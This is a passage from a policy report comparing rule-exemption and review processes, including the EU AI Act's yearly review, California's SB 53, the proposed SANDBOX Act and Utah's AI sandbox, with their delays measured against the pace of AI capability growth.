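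The Commission promised to improve its next review. The AI Office, its unit for enforcing the Act, will coordinate monitoring with national authorities and focus especially on the subjects flagged in the first review. The Commission encouraged those authorities to report harmful uses that the lists miss. It also expects to learn from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision.

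This reply conflates whether the high-risk duties work with whether the lists leave out something harmful. Nobody can answer the first question until companies have to follow the duties, but the Commission can consider the second as soon as a harm appears. It did so for sexual deepfakes, using incidents from before enforcement and a reading of the law. It could have reached a firm view on some of the other subjects in the same way.

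Some respondents wanted to prohibit emotion recognition at borders instead of treating it as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people's rights. Nobody could have supplied that evidence, since the duties will not apply until December 2027. AI researchers faced a similar problem under the copyright rules, which required proof of harm that they could hardly have collected.

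The postponement of the high-risk duties for Annex III leaves the early reviews with even less evidence. If the Commission reports every August, its 2027 review will come before those duties start, and its 2028 review will cover only eight months of experience with them. The first review with a full year of evidence would be in 2029, at the end of the first five-year term.

Reviews at this stage may also lean towards loosening the rules, because companies bear the cost of preparing for a duty before it starts, while the people it protects benefit only afterwards. The regulation's preamble refers to consultations and a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and nobody could yet offer figures on the harm the duties had prevented. The postponement wasn't necessarily wrong, since the missing standards were a real obstacle, but an early review needs evidence about harm from a source other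 than enforcement.

### The second assessment

The Commission wrote that its next assessment was due in 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. If "once a year" means by each August, the second review is also late, though the Commission could still publish it before the year ends.

It should have better evidence. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents businesses and civil society, discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice. On 18 November, member states told the AI Board about their experience with market surveillance and the prohibited practices, according to Uuk.

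Uuk reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, whether they affected the EU and what the companies changed as a result. These questions concern general-purpose models, which the yearly review doesn't cover. Still, answers from the company involved are a better source than a database of news stories, and the Commission could also question companies about the subjects it is monitoring.

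### California's yearly advice

California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have additional duties (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

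By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review how the law defines a frontier model and the two groups of developers it covers, and recommend any changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The recommendations go to the legislature, which has to pass a bill to change the definitions. The department therefore has about as much power over them as the Commission has over the EU's prohibitions.

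California avoids part of the EU's timing problem because its law took effect in January 2026 and the first advice comes a year later. The question is also narrower, so officials can use data on training runs and revenue to judge whether a threshold still covers the right companies, without waiting to see how well the duties work.

As hardware gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed compute threshold with models that are well behind the best. As training methods improve, others may build dangerous models without reaching it. The $500 million revenue threshold could similarly miss a young company with a very capable model. A yearly check should catch these problems much sooner than a legislature would by itself.

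SB 53's update clause covers only who must comply, so it does not require anyone to point out when the duties themselves go out of date. The EU's yearly review has the same limit, though the Commission must also evaluate the whole AI Act by August 2029.

California's review also depends on the law staying in force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the threat to SB 53 is a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides it.

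If the legislature ignores the advice, the old definitions stay in force. California could borrow from Article 7 and let the department's changes take effect unless lawmakers object within a few months. Updates would then not have to wait for busy legislators to act. But the department would have the power to decide which companies the law covers, so companies near the threshold would have a strong reason to lobby it.

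## Programmes and proposals that waive rules for AI companies

The yearly reviews in the EU and California do not let companies request relief from a particular rule. A US Senate bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let any company that uses AI apply for a waiver of almost any federal rule. Utah already adjusts state requirements for a few AI companies that sign agreements with it. Both are regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time under supervision while an authority relaxes some of the rules.

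### Who could apply, and for what

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. It would require the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to open a waiver programme within a year. Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an applicant would need a business in the United States or a plan to set one up. Its product would have to use AI only "in part", so both a chatbot developer and a bank with an automated loan officer would qualify.

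A company could ask for a waiver of any federal regulation or official guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not of a statute itself. The law firm Steptoe describes the scheme as, in effect, a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion.

The applicant would have to name each rule it wants waived, explain why it needs the waiver, and describe at least one benefit, which could simply be greater efficiency in its own business. It would also have to explain how the benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce those risks. Agencies would weigh the benefits against three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. Discrimination and loss of privacy would therefore count only if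 an agency could fit them into one of these categories.

The deadlines are short.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OSTP sends the application to the agencies responsible for the rules | 14 days |
| Each agency grants or refuses the waiver | 90 days, plus one extension of 30 days |
| OSTP decides an appeal against a refusal | 60 days |
| OSTP gives the company a written agreement | 45 days after the grant |

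If an agency misses its deadline, the director of OSTP must presume that the agency has no objection and may proceed with the application. A company that met no opposition could get an agreement in about five months. A company that was refused and then won on appeal would wait about seven months, plus the time spent writing the appeal. NHTSA took just over eleven months to exempt Zoox's robotaxis under its new, faster procedure.

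### Ten years, two at a time

A waiver would last two years, and its holder could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless the company had broken its agreement and couldn't fix the breach, or the relevant facts had materially changed and the company needed to file a new or amended application. The second condition resembles the Copyright Office's test for streamlined renewal. But the bill gives opponents no chance to show that something has changed, and the agency that wrote the rule has no part in the renewal decision.

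Taken literally, the condition would require almost every holder to apply again, because few AI products stay the same for two years. OSTP would probably read it more loosely, since the programme's stated purposes all concern developing AI, creating jobs and expanding economic opportunity.

The official text from the U.S. Congress sets these duties for waiver holders:

- tell OSTP and the relevant agencies within 72 hours about any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice
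- warn consumers on a public website that the product is a test and may not work as intended
- report on users, risks, incidents and benefits 40 days after the start, just after the halfway mark and 30 days before the end.

The final report would be due on the last day for requesting a first renewal, which could leave OSTP only a month to read it before the waiver expired. The bill has no provision for a longer review.

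The director could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement and failed to correct the breach within 30 days. If a product caused unforeseen harm while the company kept to every term, the bill would give OSTP no express power to stop it. NHTSA kept such a power over Zoox and can order its whole fleet off the road.

OSTP would send Congress a yearly report listing each waiver holder, the rules waived, the consumers affected and any harm to the public. Each May it would also send a list of rules it thought Congress should amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Any member could then introduce a resolution to do so, and committees could not delay it for more than a few weeks. The programme would end after 12 years.

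That yearly list would connect waivers to permanent rules more directly than any of the exemption processes in copyright, electronics or aviation, but it would mostly loosen rules. The director could also recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", whether or not a company had tested operating without it.

### A stalled bill and its relatives

The bill went to Cruz's own committee and seems to have stayed there. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the introduction.

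A narrower version came close to a vote as part of the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets. The bill included "AI Innovation Labs" in which companies could test AI in financial services under relaxed rules. According to the ACLU (2026), companies could have sought waivers of any financial regulator's rules, including those on privacy and civil rights. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that a coalition of 78 organisations asked Senate leaders to remove the provision. The bill then lost a procedural vote on 15 September 2026 and stalled, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). The defeat is weak evidence of what senators thought of the labs, which were a small part of a fight over cryptocurrency.

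The main AI bills of 2026 have moved away from waivers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists no waiver scheme. That House draft would instead ask GAO which federal rules hold back AI innovation. In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). Nobody had published the Senate bill's text by mid-September.

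### The case for waivers

Cruz presents the SANDBOX Act as the first step of a light-touch policy that would simplify regulation for American developers while keeping them accountable. President Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed the sandbox idea, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. At the September 2025 hearing, Cruz answered the charge that companies would escape the law by saying, "To be clear, a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass." He said people who create or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*.

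The bill partly supports him. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages, and a waiver would protect a company only from enforcement of the rules named in it. But a company with a waiver from a safety rule would not have to follow the same law as its competitors.

A better argument for waivers is that regulators could learn from them. National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues that close monitoring gives regulators first-hand knowledge of a technology, which they can use to revise or remove outdated requirements. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, wants better-designed sandboxes and rules adjusted in light of the evidence.

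Supporters can also point to how agencies have acted when left to themselves. NHTSA, for example, never decided two General Motors petitions. If it had refused them, the company would at least have learned what to fix.

### Favours, expertise and silence

James Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, objects that the bill would let the White House hand out exemptions to individual businesses as political favours, with little transparency or oversight. Goodwin is policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation. The bill's structure creates this risk under any president, because OSTP is part of the White House, its director would decide appeals and renewals, and each waiver could be worth a great deal to one firm and nothing to its rivals.

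Two provisions in the bill could limit favouritism. The yearly report would name every waiver holder, so Congress could see who had benefited. The director could also apply for a waiver on his or her own initiative, and any company could then apply to use it on the same terms. Such a waiver would be more like a class exemption than a favour to one company, but the director wouldn't have to use this route. If an agency refused the director's application, the director would decide whether the refusal stood.

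Critics also worry that experts would lose control. The director could overrule the FDA on a medical device or NHTSA on a brake after deciding that the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" the agency had raised. The director would have to explain in writing how the company had met those concerns, which is a real safeguard. A second opinion is also useful when an agency refuses mainly to avoid embarrassment. But that opinion would come from an office that is charged with promoting AI and has no laboratories or inspectors. An independent panel could make agencies give reasons without having that conflict of interest.

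The American Prospect argues that details throughout the bill favour applicants. To refuse a waiver, for example, an agency would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm was and why it couldn't grant part of the request. Since the company holds most of the evidence about its product, an agency that was merely unsure would find this explanation hard to write.

Under the bill, an agency that did not respond in writing would be presumed to agree. Delay under the EU's electronics rules helps companies that already have an exemption, but approval by silence would help any applicant, especially when agencies were busiest. The FAA set a target of 120 days for drone exemptions, the same time the bill would allow with the extension, and fell behind when applications surged. Under the bill, OSTP could have treated the backlogged requests as unopposed.

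An agency's silence could also make a waiver harder to challenge. The bill lists an agency's written decision among the actions that courts may review, but an agency that misses its deadline hasn't issued one. Opponents might still be able to sue over the agreement that follows, though the bill is unclear on this.

The usual defence of approval by silence is that agencies respond to deadlines only if missing them has consequences. That is probably true, and the years General Motors waited support it. But the public doesn't have to bear those consequences. A missed deadline could send the application to another reviewer, who would have to decide it on the evidence, or allow a small trial with a fixed number of users.

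The waivers look too long to justify as testing. A coalition letter on the website of the WGA, the screenwriters' union, argues that ten years is far longer than any pilot needs, and Lawfare warns that companies might end up permanently exempt from the waived rules. Four years of safe operation gives regulators what they need to change the rule for everyone, so a product that still needs a special waiver in its ninth year is probably no longer an experiment.

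### Utah's agreements

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that wants to test a product signs an agreement with the office and with the agency that regulates its field. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, the agreement can adjust how one specific rule applies while the test runs. For example, it may give the company time to correct a breach before the state penalises it, or reduce the fine.

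ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers that schools can offer, signed the first agreement in December 2024. If the app provides therapy that legally requires a licence, the company has 30 days to correct the problem, TechBuzz News (2024) reported. In return, it must refer severe cases to trusted adults and connect users with licensed therapists when the app oversteps. The second agreement was with Dentacor, whose AI helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

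The third caused most of the controversy. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions without a doctor, which neither state nor federal law technically allows, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements but can't waive federal ones, so the pilot also depends on the FDA, which has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. By July 2026 Utah's medical board wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026).

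The state has nonetheless expanded the programme. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) described pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Including ElizaChat and Dentacor, at least six companies have taken part in just under two years. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reported that the new pilots extend to acne care and postpartum physical therapy and that the state has brought in outside evaluators.

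### What Utah has learned

The evaluators are useful because the early evidence came from the companies. Doctronic cited a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the human clinicians' 99.2% of the time. That result is encouraging, but deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an existing prescription has become unsafe.

The terms of the pilot should produce better data. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. This would catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule for samples with no failures, and that would be far too high for a harmful drug interaction. The state needs records of what happens to patients after the initial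 review, from somebody other than the company.

Utah has changed some rules since the programme began, but it is hard to trace the changes to the tests. In March 2025 the state passed a law on mental health chatbots, a subject that the office had studied. ElizaChat had signed its agreement less than four months earlier, so results from that trial can have had little influence on the law. The office's conversations with companies and clinicians probably had more. In September 2026, lawmakers still expected to base new AI rules on what the office was learning, according to *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026).

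The clearest change was to the programme itself. A 2026 law, H.B. 320, added "joint interpretation agreements", in which a company, the office and the relevant agency settle how an existing law applies to an AI product. The Better Utah Institute notes that the law also opened the agreements to public bodies beyond state agencies, including courts. An early ruling of this kind would have helped the AI researchers who petitioned the US Copyright Office. If the state publishes an interpretation, it can also help other companies in the same position.

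### Texas, Europe and the older financial sandboxes

Texas opened an AI sandbox on 1 January 2026 under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Companies can test for up to 36 months, so the first tests may not end until 2029. The state's attorney general may not punish them for breaking rules that the state has waived, but the state can't waive the act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to incite people to harm themselves. Participants report every quarter, and the state's technology department must send the legislature yearly recommendations for changing the law.

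The EU's sandboxes offer much less relief. The AI Act originally gave every member state until August 2026 to set one up. Companies in a sandbox must still follow the Act, but authorities won't fine them for breaches if they keep to the agreed plan and follow official guidance in good faith. They remain liable for any damage they cause. At the end they receive a report they can use to help show compliance. Demand may stay low for a while, because the duties for most high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

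Financial regulators have run sandboxes for longer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms that entered it went on to raise about 15% more capital than comparable firms and were about 50% more likely to raise any. This is good evidence that sandboxes help the companies in them, probably because investors take admission as a sign of quality. The study didn't measure whether customers were better off or whether the regulator wrote better rules.

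In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning, a letter stating that the Bureau had no plans to take action against the company over its credit model. The letter, which was not a formal waiver, required Upstart to report results. Two years later the Bureau announced that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. The figures came from the company's own analyses.

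In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to the model, and the Bureau needed time to review them. Upstart asked the Bureau to end the arrangement so that the company could update the model without waiting. An AI company that changes its product every few months may similarly decide that a supervised waiver isn't worth the delay, especially if the regulator rarely enforces the rule.

### One company at a time

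Unlike the copyright exemption for scanner repair, Utah's agreements cover only the company that signs. A competitor with an equally safe product has to negotiate its own agreement, and the state can accept or refuse its terms. This helps firms that have lawyers and contacts in government.

Negotiation has advantages too. Utah could ask Doctronic for doctors' reviews and ElizaChat for a way to reach trusted adults, whereas a single rule for all health AI would have suited neither company well. An authority can also stop one test without affecting the others.

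The drawback is that outsiders get involved late. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The medical board was not a party to the agreement. Under the SANDBOX Act, the public could comment on the general criteria for reviewing applications but would have no right to comment on individual applications. Agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts, but could do so without hearing from patients or borrowers. By contrast, NHTSA asked for public comment on Zoox's application before deciding.

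Outsiders also have less access to the evidence. A copyright petitioner must make its case on a public record, where opponents can challenge it and later petitioners can reuse it. A company in a sandbox reports to its supervisor, and the SANDBOX Act would not require it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. OSTP's yearly report to Congress would include the application files, which is more than many agencies disclose, but independent researchers would still depend on what the company had chosen to measure.

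## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the processes does well on all four yardsticks. The FAA's drone exemptions came quickly but taught the agency little about safety. The methyl bromide reviews brought exemptions down to nothing, though they began with more gas than growers needed. (The table leaves out the SANDBOX Act because Congress hasn't passed it.)

| Process | Who takes part | Who must prove the case | Who gains influence | Wait for a change |
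|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemptions | Many users and academics, fewer but well-funded opponents | Users for a new exemption, opponents at renewal | Groups that can afford every round | 14 to 50 months |
| EU electronics exemptions | Manufacturers, few outsiders | Applicants, though missing data has helped them | Companies already exempt | Over 2 years on average, 7 at worst |
| Methyl bromide exemptions | Governments, for their growers | The applying government | Growers with a powerful government | 12 to 24 months |
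| US drone exemptions | Thousands of operators | The operator, often by matching an earlier case | No clear winner | Up to 7 months at first |
| US driverless vehicles | A few manufacturers, with public comment | The manufacturer | Companies that can afford to wait | 11 months, 16 months or no decision |
| EU AI Act yearly review | Governments and 547 respondents | Whoever wants a change | The Commission | At least 15 to 27 months |
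| California's yearly advice | One state department | Nobody in particular | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Utah's AI agreements | One company at a time | The company, in negotiation | Companies that sign | Varies |

Participation depends more on how hard it is to contribute than on who is allowed to, which is why the EU's AI questionnaire drew far more answers than its consultation on lead alloys. The people an exemption would harm usually don't take part. Copyright is an exception because those who fear harm from its exemptions are organised industries.

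McCray and colleagues wondered why neither businesses nor campaigners press US agencies to reopen old rules. They guessed that firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear losing past gains if they have to defend them repeatedly. The campaigners' fear is reasonable, since documentary makers spent more than a decade defending one copyright exemption.

Companies gained most where they already had an exemption or knew something the agency didn't. Device manufacturers could choose when to describe how they license repair software, and electronics makers kept selling while the Commission looked for data. Neither group had to win over an official to benefit, so stricter lobbying rules would have changed little.

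### How long a change has to wait

In copyright, petitioners must file months before the record cut-off, so the petition deadline is the best point to count the delay from. If a petition takes L months to become a rule and rounds come every T months, the delay for a change is between L and L + T months, and L + T/2 months on average.

For the copyright process, L is about 14 months, because the U.S. Copyright Office stopped accepting petitions in August 2026 for exemptions that start in October 2027. T is 36 months. The wait for a change is therefore 14 to 50 months, and averages 32.

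The last column of the next table compares these delays with the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

| Process | T (months) | L (months) | Wait (months) | Average wait | Doublings in AI task length |
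|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright exemptions | 36 | 14 | 14–50 | 32 | 7.4 |
| Copyright exemptions, if rounds were yearly | 12 | 14 | 14–26 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Yearly review of the EU's high-risk list | 12 | 15 | 15–27 | 21 | 4.9 |
| Methyl bromide exemptions | 12 | 12 | 12–24 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Application at any time (Zoox) | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2.6 |
| Application at any time (the FAA's drone target) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 |

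The EU figure covers the twelve months between the end of the incident data and the report, plus three months for Parliament or the Council to object. It excludes the time the Commission would need to draft a change.

Holding copyright rounds every year would only cut the average wait from 32 months to 20. Taking a month off the decision time (L) shortens the average wait by a month, twice as much as taking a month off the interval between rounds (T). Yearly rounds would also overlap, so petitioners would have to file for the next round before they knew the result of the last. An agency that wants faster rules should therefore first shorten the time it takes to decide.

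The measured change over 32 months is almost as large as the table suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 32 months later. METR's estimate rose roughly 90-fold, from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. If a rule had become obsolete on the day GPT-4 came out, the copyright process would on average have replaced it around the time Opus 4.5 came out.

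METR's figures cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the doubling time depends on the tasks used. It is 165 days since 2023 on an older set of tasks and 89 days since 2024 on the newer set. Even at the slowest rate METR reports, a doubling about every 196 days since 2019, the increase over 32 months would be about 30-fold.

The formula probably understates the delay, because it assumes that petitioners have their evidence ready and win the first time. If a petition has the same chance p of winning in each round, failed attempts add T(1 − p)/p months on average. For a copyright petition with a 50% chance, this adds 36 months and brings the average wait to 68 months. Public Knowledge and iFixit lost three years when they failed to win an exemption for commercial equipment in 2021.

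Evidence can also go out of date during the wait. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, notes that AI rules describe systems in general terms, while the evidence of compliance always comes from a specific system. None of the provider contracts it examined required the provider to keep a particular model stable or give notice of changes to it. Some providers publish notice periods anyway, but they hadn't kept to them in either of the two cases the study could check. A petitioner could therefore win an exemption based on tests of a model that its developer had already withdrawn.

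### The expiry default

The methyl bromide and EU electronics cases fit the idea that an exemption puts pressure on its holder if it expires by default, but not if it continues until officials decide whether to renew it.

Copyright exemptions also lapse by default, yet the list has grown from two classes to more than twenty. A lapse rule makes exemption holders ask again, but it doesn't give the authority a reason to refuse. Methyl bromide reviewers had grounds to refuse because they could count tonnes and point to substitutes. Digital locks had spread to more products, so the longer copyright list isn't a sign of failure.

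The default seems mainly to determine who is harmed when nobody acts. The lapse of a copyright exemption hurt disabled video game players, while the Commission's slowness in the EU hurt makers of mercury-free lamps.

Research on sunset clauses, which end a law, rule or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it, offers some evidence from other fields. It needs careful handling because a sunset clause usually removes an obligation when it takes effect, rather than restoring one as an expiring exemption does. An article in Lawfare recommends sunset clauses because a rule would then be renewed only if evidence supported it. For an AI safety duty, that would put the burden of producing the evidence on regulators, who know far less about the systems than developers do.

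*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) summarises a study of temporary laws in Israel. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.5% in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth. Most of the laws in the study expired, although scholars had commonly assumed that legislators nearly always renew such laws. However, the findings cast doubt on the idea that temporary laws lead to better or more experimental regulation, so an end date can remove a law without anyone learning whether it worked.

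The American evidence on sunset laws is mixed. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, but that enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and several states repealed or replaced theirs. Ryan Quandt of the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, studied state sunset laws from 1963 to 2022. The institute's *New Research* summarises his results as showing that sunset laws clear out low-value agencies and rules once, and only if the threat of expiry is credible and legislators have the capacity to review properly.

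Quandt's estimate that reviewing agencies this way raised states' GDP per person by 27% to 60% is too large to take at face value. The point about capacity is more believable. The EU electronics case supports it, since the Commission had almost no staff for exemptions and the end dates came to have little effect.

### The burden of proof

Nearly every exemption process puts the formal burden of proof on the applicant, so that burden can't explain why the results differ. The processes differ in who wins when nobody has enough evidence. The AI researchers lost their copyright petition in that situation, while companies using leaded copper won in much the same one. The SANDBOX Act would even let an agency's silence count in the applicant's favour.

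Some applicants also had no good way to get the evidence. General Motors could best have shown how well its cars drove by running the fleet, but it needed an exemption to run it.

The methyl bromide rules handled this problem best, because a government seeking an exemption had to show that somebody was testing alternatives. The EU electronics rules had no such condition.

Public money can also pay for the missing evidence. The best example that McCray and colleagues found is the US programme for air pollution standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must by law review every five years. Congress gave the agency more money than it had asked for to study fine particles, along with a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. As the evidence improved, the agency stopped measuring all airborne particles and began to limit those smaller than 10 micrometres, and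 later 2.5 micrometres. Some of its pollution standards became stricter after review and others looser.

The aviation standard discussed in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* offers a model for products that keep changing. It distinguishes changes that affect what regulators relied on from changes that demonstrably don't. The applicant, not the certifier, has to show which kind a change is. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to show that each update left its earlier test results valid, or test again.

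### Independent checks and enforceable deadlines

McCray and colleagues found their five adaptive programmes among 32 US initiatives to review existing rules. Six agencies had promised to review their rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had done so. NHTSA actively studied its past safety rules, but its staff knew of no rule that the agency had changed as a result.

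In all five programmes that qualified, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air accidents but leaves the rules to the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over faulty cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft. Authorities have carried out over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport.

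This is suggestive, but the survey didn't compare those five with similar programmes that lacked the separation. Congress or another outsider imposed the arrangement in each case, so the programmes may instead have worked because powerful people cared about them.

The exemption cases give partial support. The methyl bromide committee and the FDA both strengthened the decisions they advised on, although the committee gave way to American pressure in 2004. The EU electronics case is the counterexample, because outside consultants' advice had little force while the Commission could take as long as it liked.

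Somebody outside the agency has to enforce its deadlines. The EPA often missed its five-year schedule, and several of its reviews began only after opponents sued and won court orders. Such lawsuits are not customary in the EU. The European Court of Auditors checked the timing of 85 Commission reviews of EU laws and found 69 late, by just over a year on average, and the Commission rarely explained why. The delay to the first AI Act review was therefore fairly typical.

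The Commission's own guidance may also work against frequent reviews. It advises officials to evaluate a law only once they have at least three full years of data. The yearly AI review is lighter than a full evaluation, but officials who are used to that advice will probably consider most yearly changes premature.

### From exemptions to permanent rules

An exemption process should get quicker if the authority turns repeated exemptions into a general rule. The drone and copyright cases both support this. Part 107 ended the need for thousands of individual drone requests. The Librarian of Congress can't make a copyright exemption permanent, so supporters keep filing for uses that hardly anyone disputes, and phone owners had to go to Congress over unlocking.

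None of the cases shows an agency writing a permanent rule because of what it learned from exemptions, since the FAA and NHTSA both began drafting too early for that. The agencies changed their rules because Congress or the government told them to, or because they had already decided to.

One reason may be that exemptions test products. *Regulatory Experiments Guide for Public Administrations*, from the German research institute Öko-Institut, distinguishes sandboxes, which lift a rule so that somebody can try an innovation, from trials that test a new rule on a limited group or area before it applies to everyone. Zoox's monthly reports will show how its vehicles drive under one set of conditions, but not whether a different standard would have kept people equally safe at lower cost.

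Ranchordás (2015) argues that regulators who can't predict an innovation should consider temporary rules that they test and review systematically. None of the exemption processes has compared companies under a trial rule with similar companies under the old one, so there is little evidence on how well the idea works.

The methyl bromide exemptions never became permanent because the treaty was meant to end use of the chemical. Whether an exemption should turn into a permanent rule depends on whether the exempted conduct is supposed to end.

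### What so few cases can show

Seven working processes are too few to decide among four explanations, and they also differ in subject, country, budget and the power of the companies involved. The methyl bromide process combines a lapse rule, a duty to research, an independent committee and yearly decisions with good substitutes and international funding, and nobody can say which of these mattered most. Well-known processes are also easier to study because they leave more records than failed or forgotten ones.

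Comparisons within a single process are stronger than comparisons across processes because fewer other things differ. The EU gave up methyl bromide much faster than the United States under the same procedure, which suggests that a government's willingness to stop using it matters. NHTSA treated Nuro and General Motors differently, which may have been because the evidence was harder to judge in one case than in the other.

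Missing evidence and late decisions recur in very different fields, which is a fairly good reason to attend to them. The argument for independent checks is weaker, and the argument that exemptions produce better permanent rules is weaker still. The delay figures are better supported because they follow from published timetables.

### A testing duty when capabilities jump

Suppose a law bars developers from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until an outside laboratory has spent 60 days testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. Researchers then publish a technique that lets small models reason for much longer before they answer. A model trained with a hundredth as much computing can now match those above the threshold. The same technique makes possible automated testers that do the laboratory's 60 days of work in a week.

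The duty is now too strict, because a week of testing is enough, and too loose, because developers can release dangerous small models untested. The second failure is realistic. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. Existing legal thresholds ignore computation after training.

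If the authority copies the three-year copyright timetable and the last petition deadline was in August, developers can't ask for the shorter test until the next deadline, 31 months after the jump. The exemption starts 45 months after the jump. The testing laboratory will probably oppose the developers, since it would lose most of its income.

The round can't do anything about the small models, because an exemption can't extend a duty to models the law doesn't already cover. If legislators had applied the duty to every general-purpose model and given the small ones a three-year exemption, opponents could have contested its renewal, but their deadline would also have passed before January. The authority would have renewed the exemption that October on evidence from before the jump, and small models would have stayed exempt for another three years.

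Suppose a yearly review follows the timetable of the first AI Act review, and the authority can change both the threshold and the length of the test. The authority stops collecting evidence on 31 May, reports a year later and changes the rules that August at the earliest, 19 months after the jump. It can tighten and loosen the rules in the same decision, which isn't possible in the exemption round.

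It might also decide to do neither. In the first five months, few people may have used the small models for serious attacks, and a reviewer who wants proof of harm would put the subject on a monitoring list, which adds another year. If the authority can only advise the legislature, as in California, the change also has to wait for a bill.

Suppose the law instead lets a specific event trigger a review. Any developer or outside tester who finds that a model below the threshold passes a specified cyberattack test must tell the authority within 15 days. The authority then has 30 days to decide whether to extend the duty to similar models for six months, and it takes public comments during those months before making a lasting decision. Small models would come under the duty by mid-February, and a lasting rule could follow in August.

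NHTSA can stop Zoox's fleet at once, but only because Zoox accepted that condition in return for its exemption. None of the processes has tightened a general rule that quickly. The FAA couldn't keep to its 120-day target for long, even for routine requests.

The default matters again if the six months end without a decision. If the temporary duty then lapses, developers gain by supplying evidence slowly, but if it continues, the authority has no reason to finish. One compromise would be to let the duty lapse unless a developer has withheld data the authority requested. Under such a rule, device manufacturers would have had a reason to describe their repair software much earlier.

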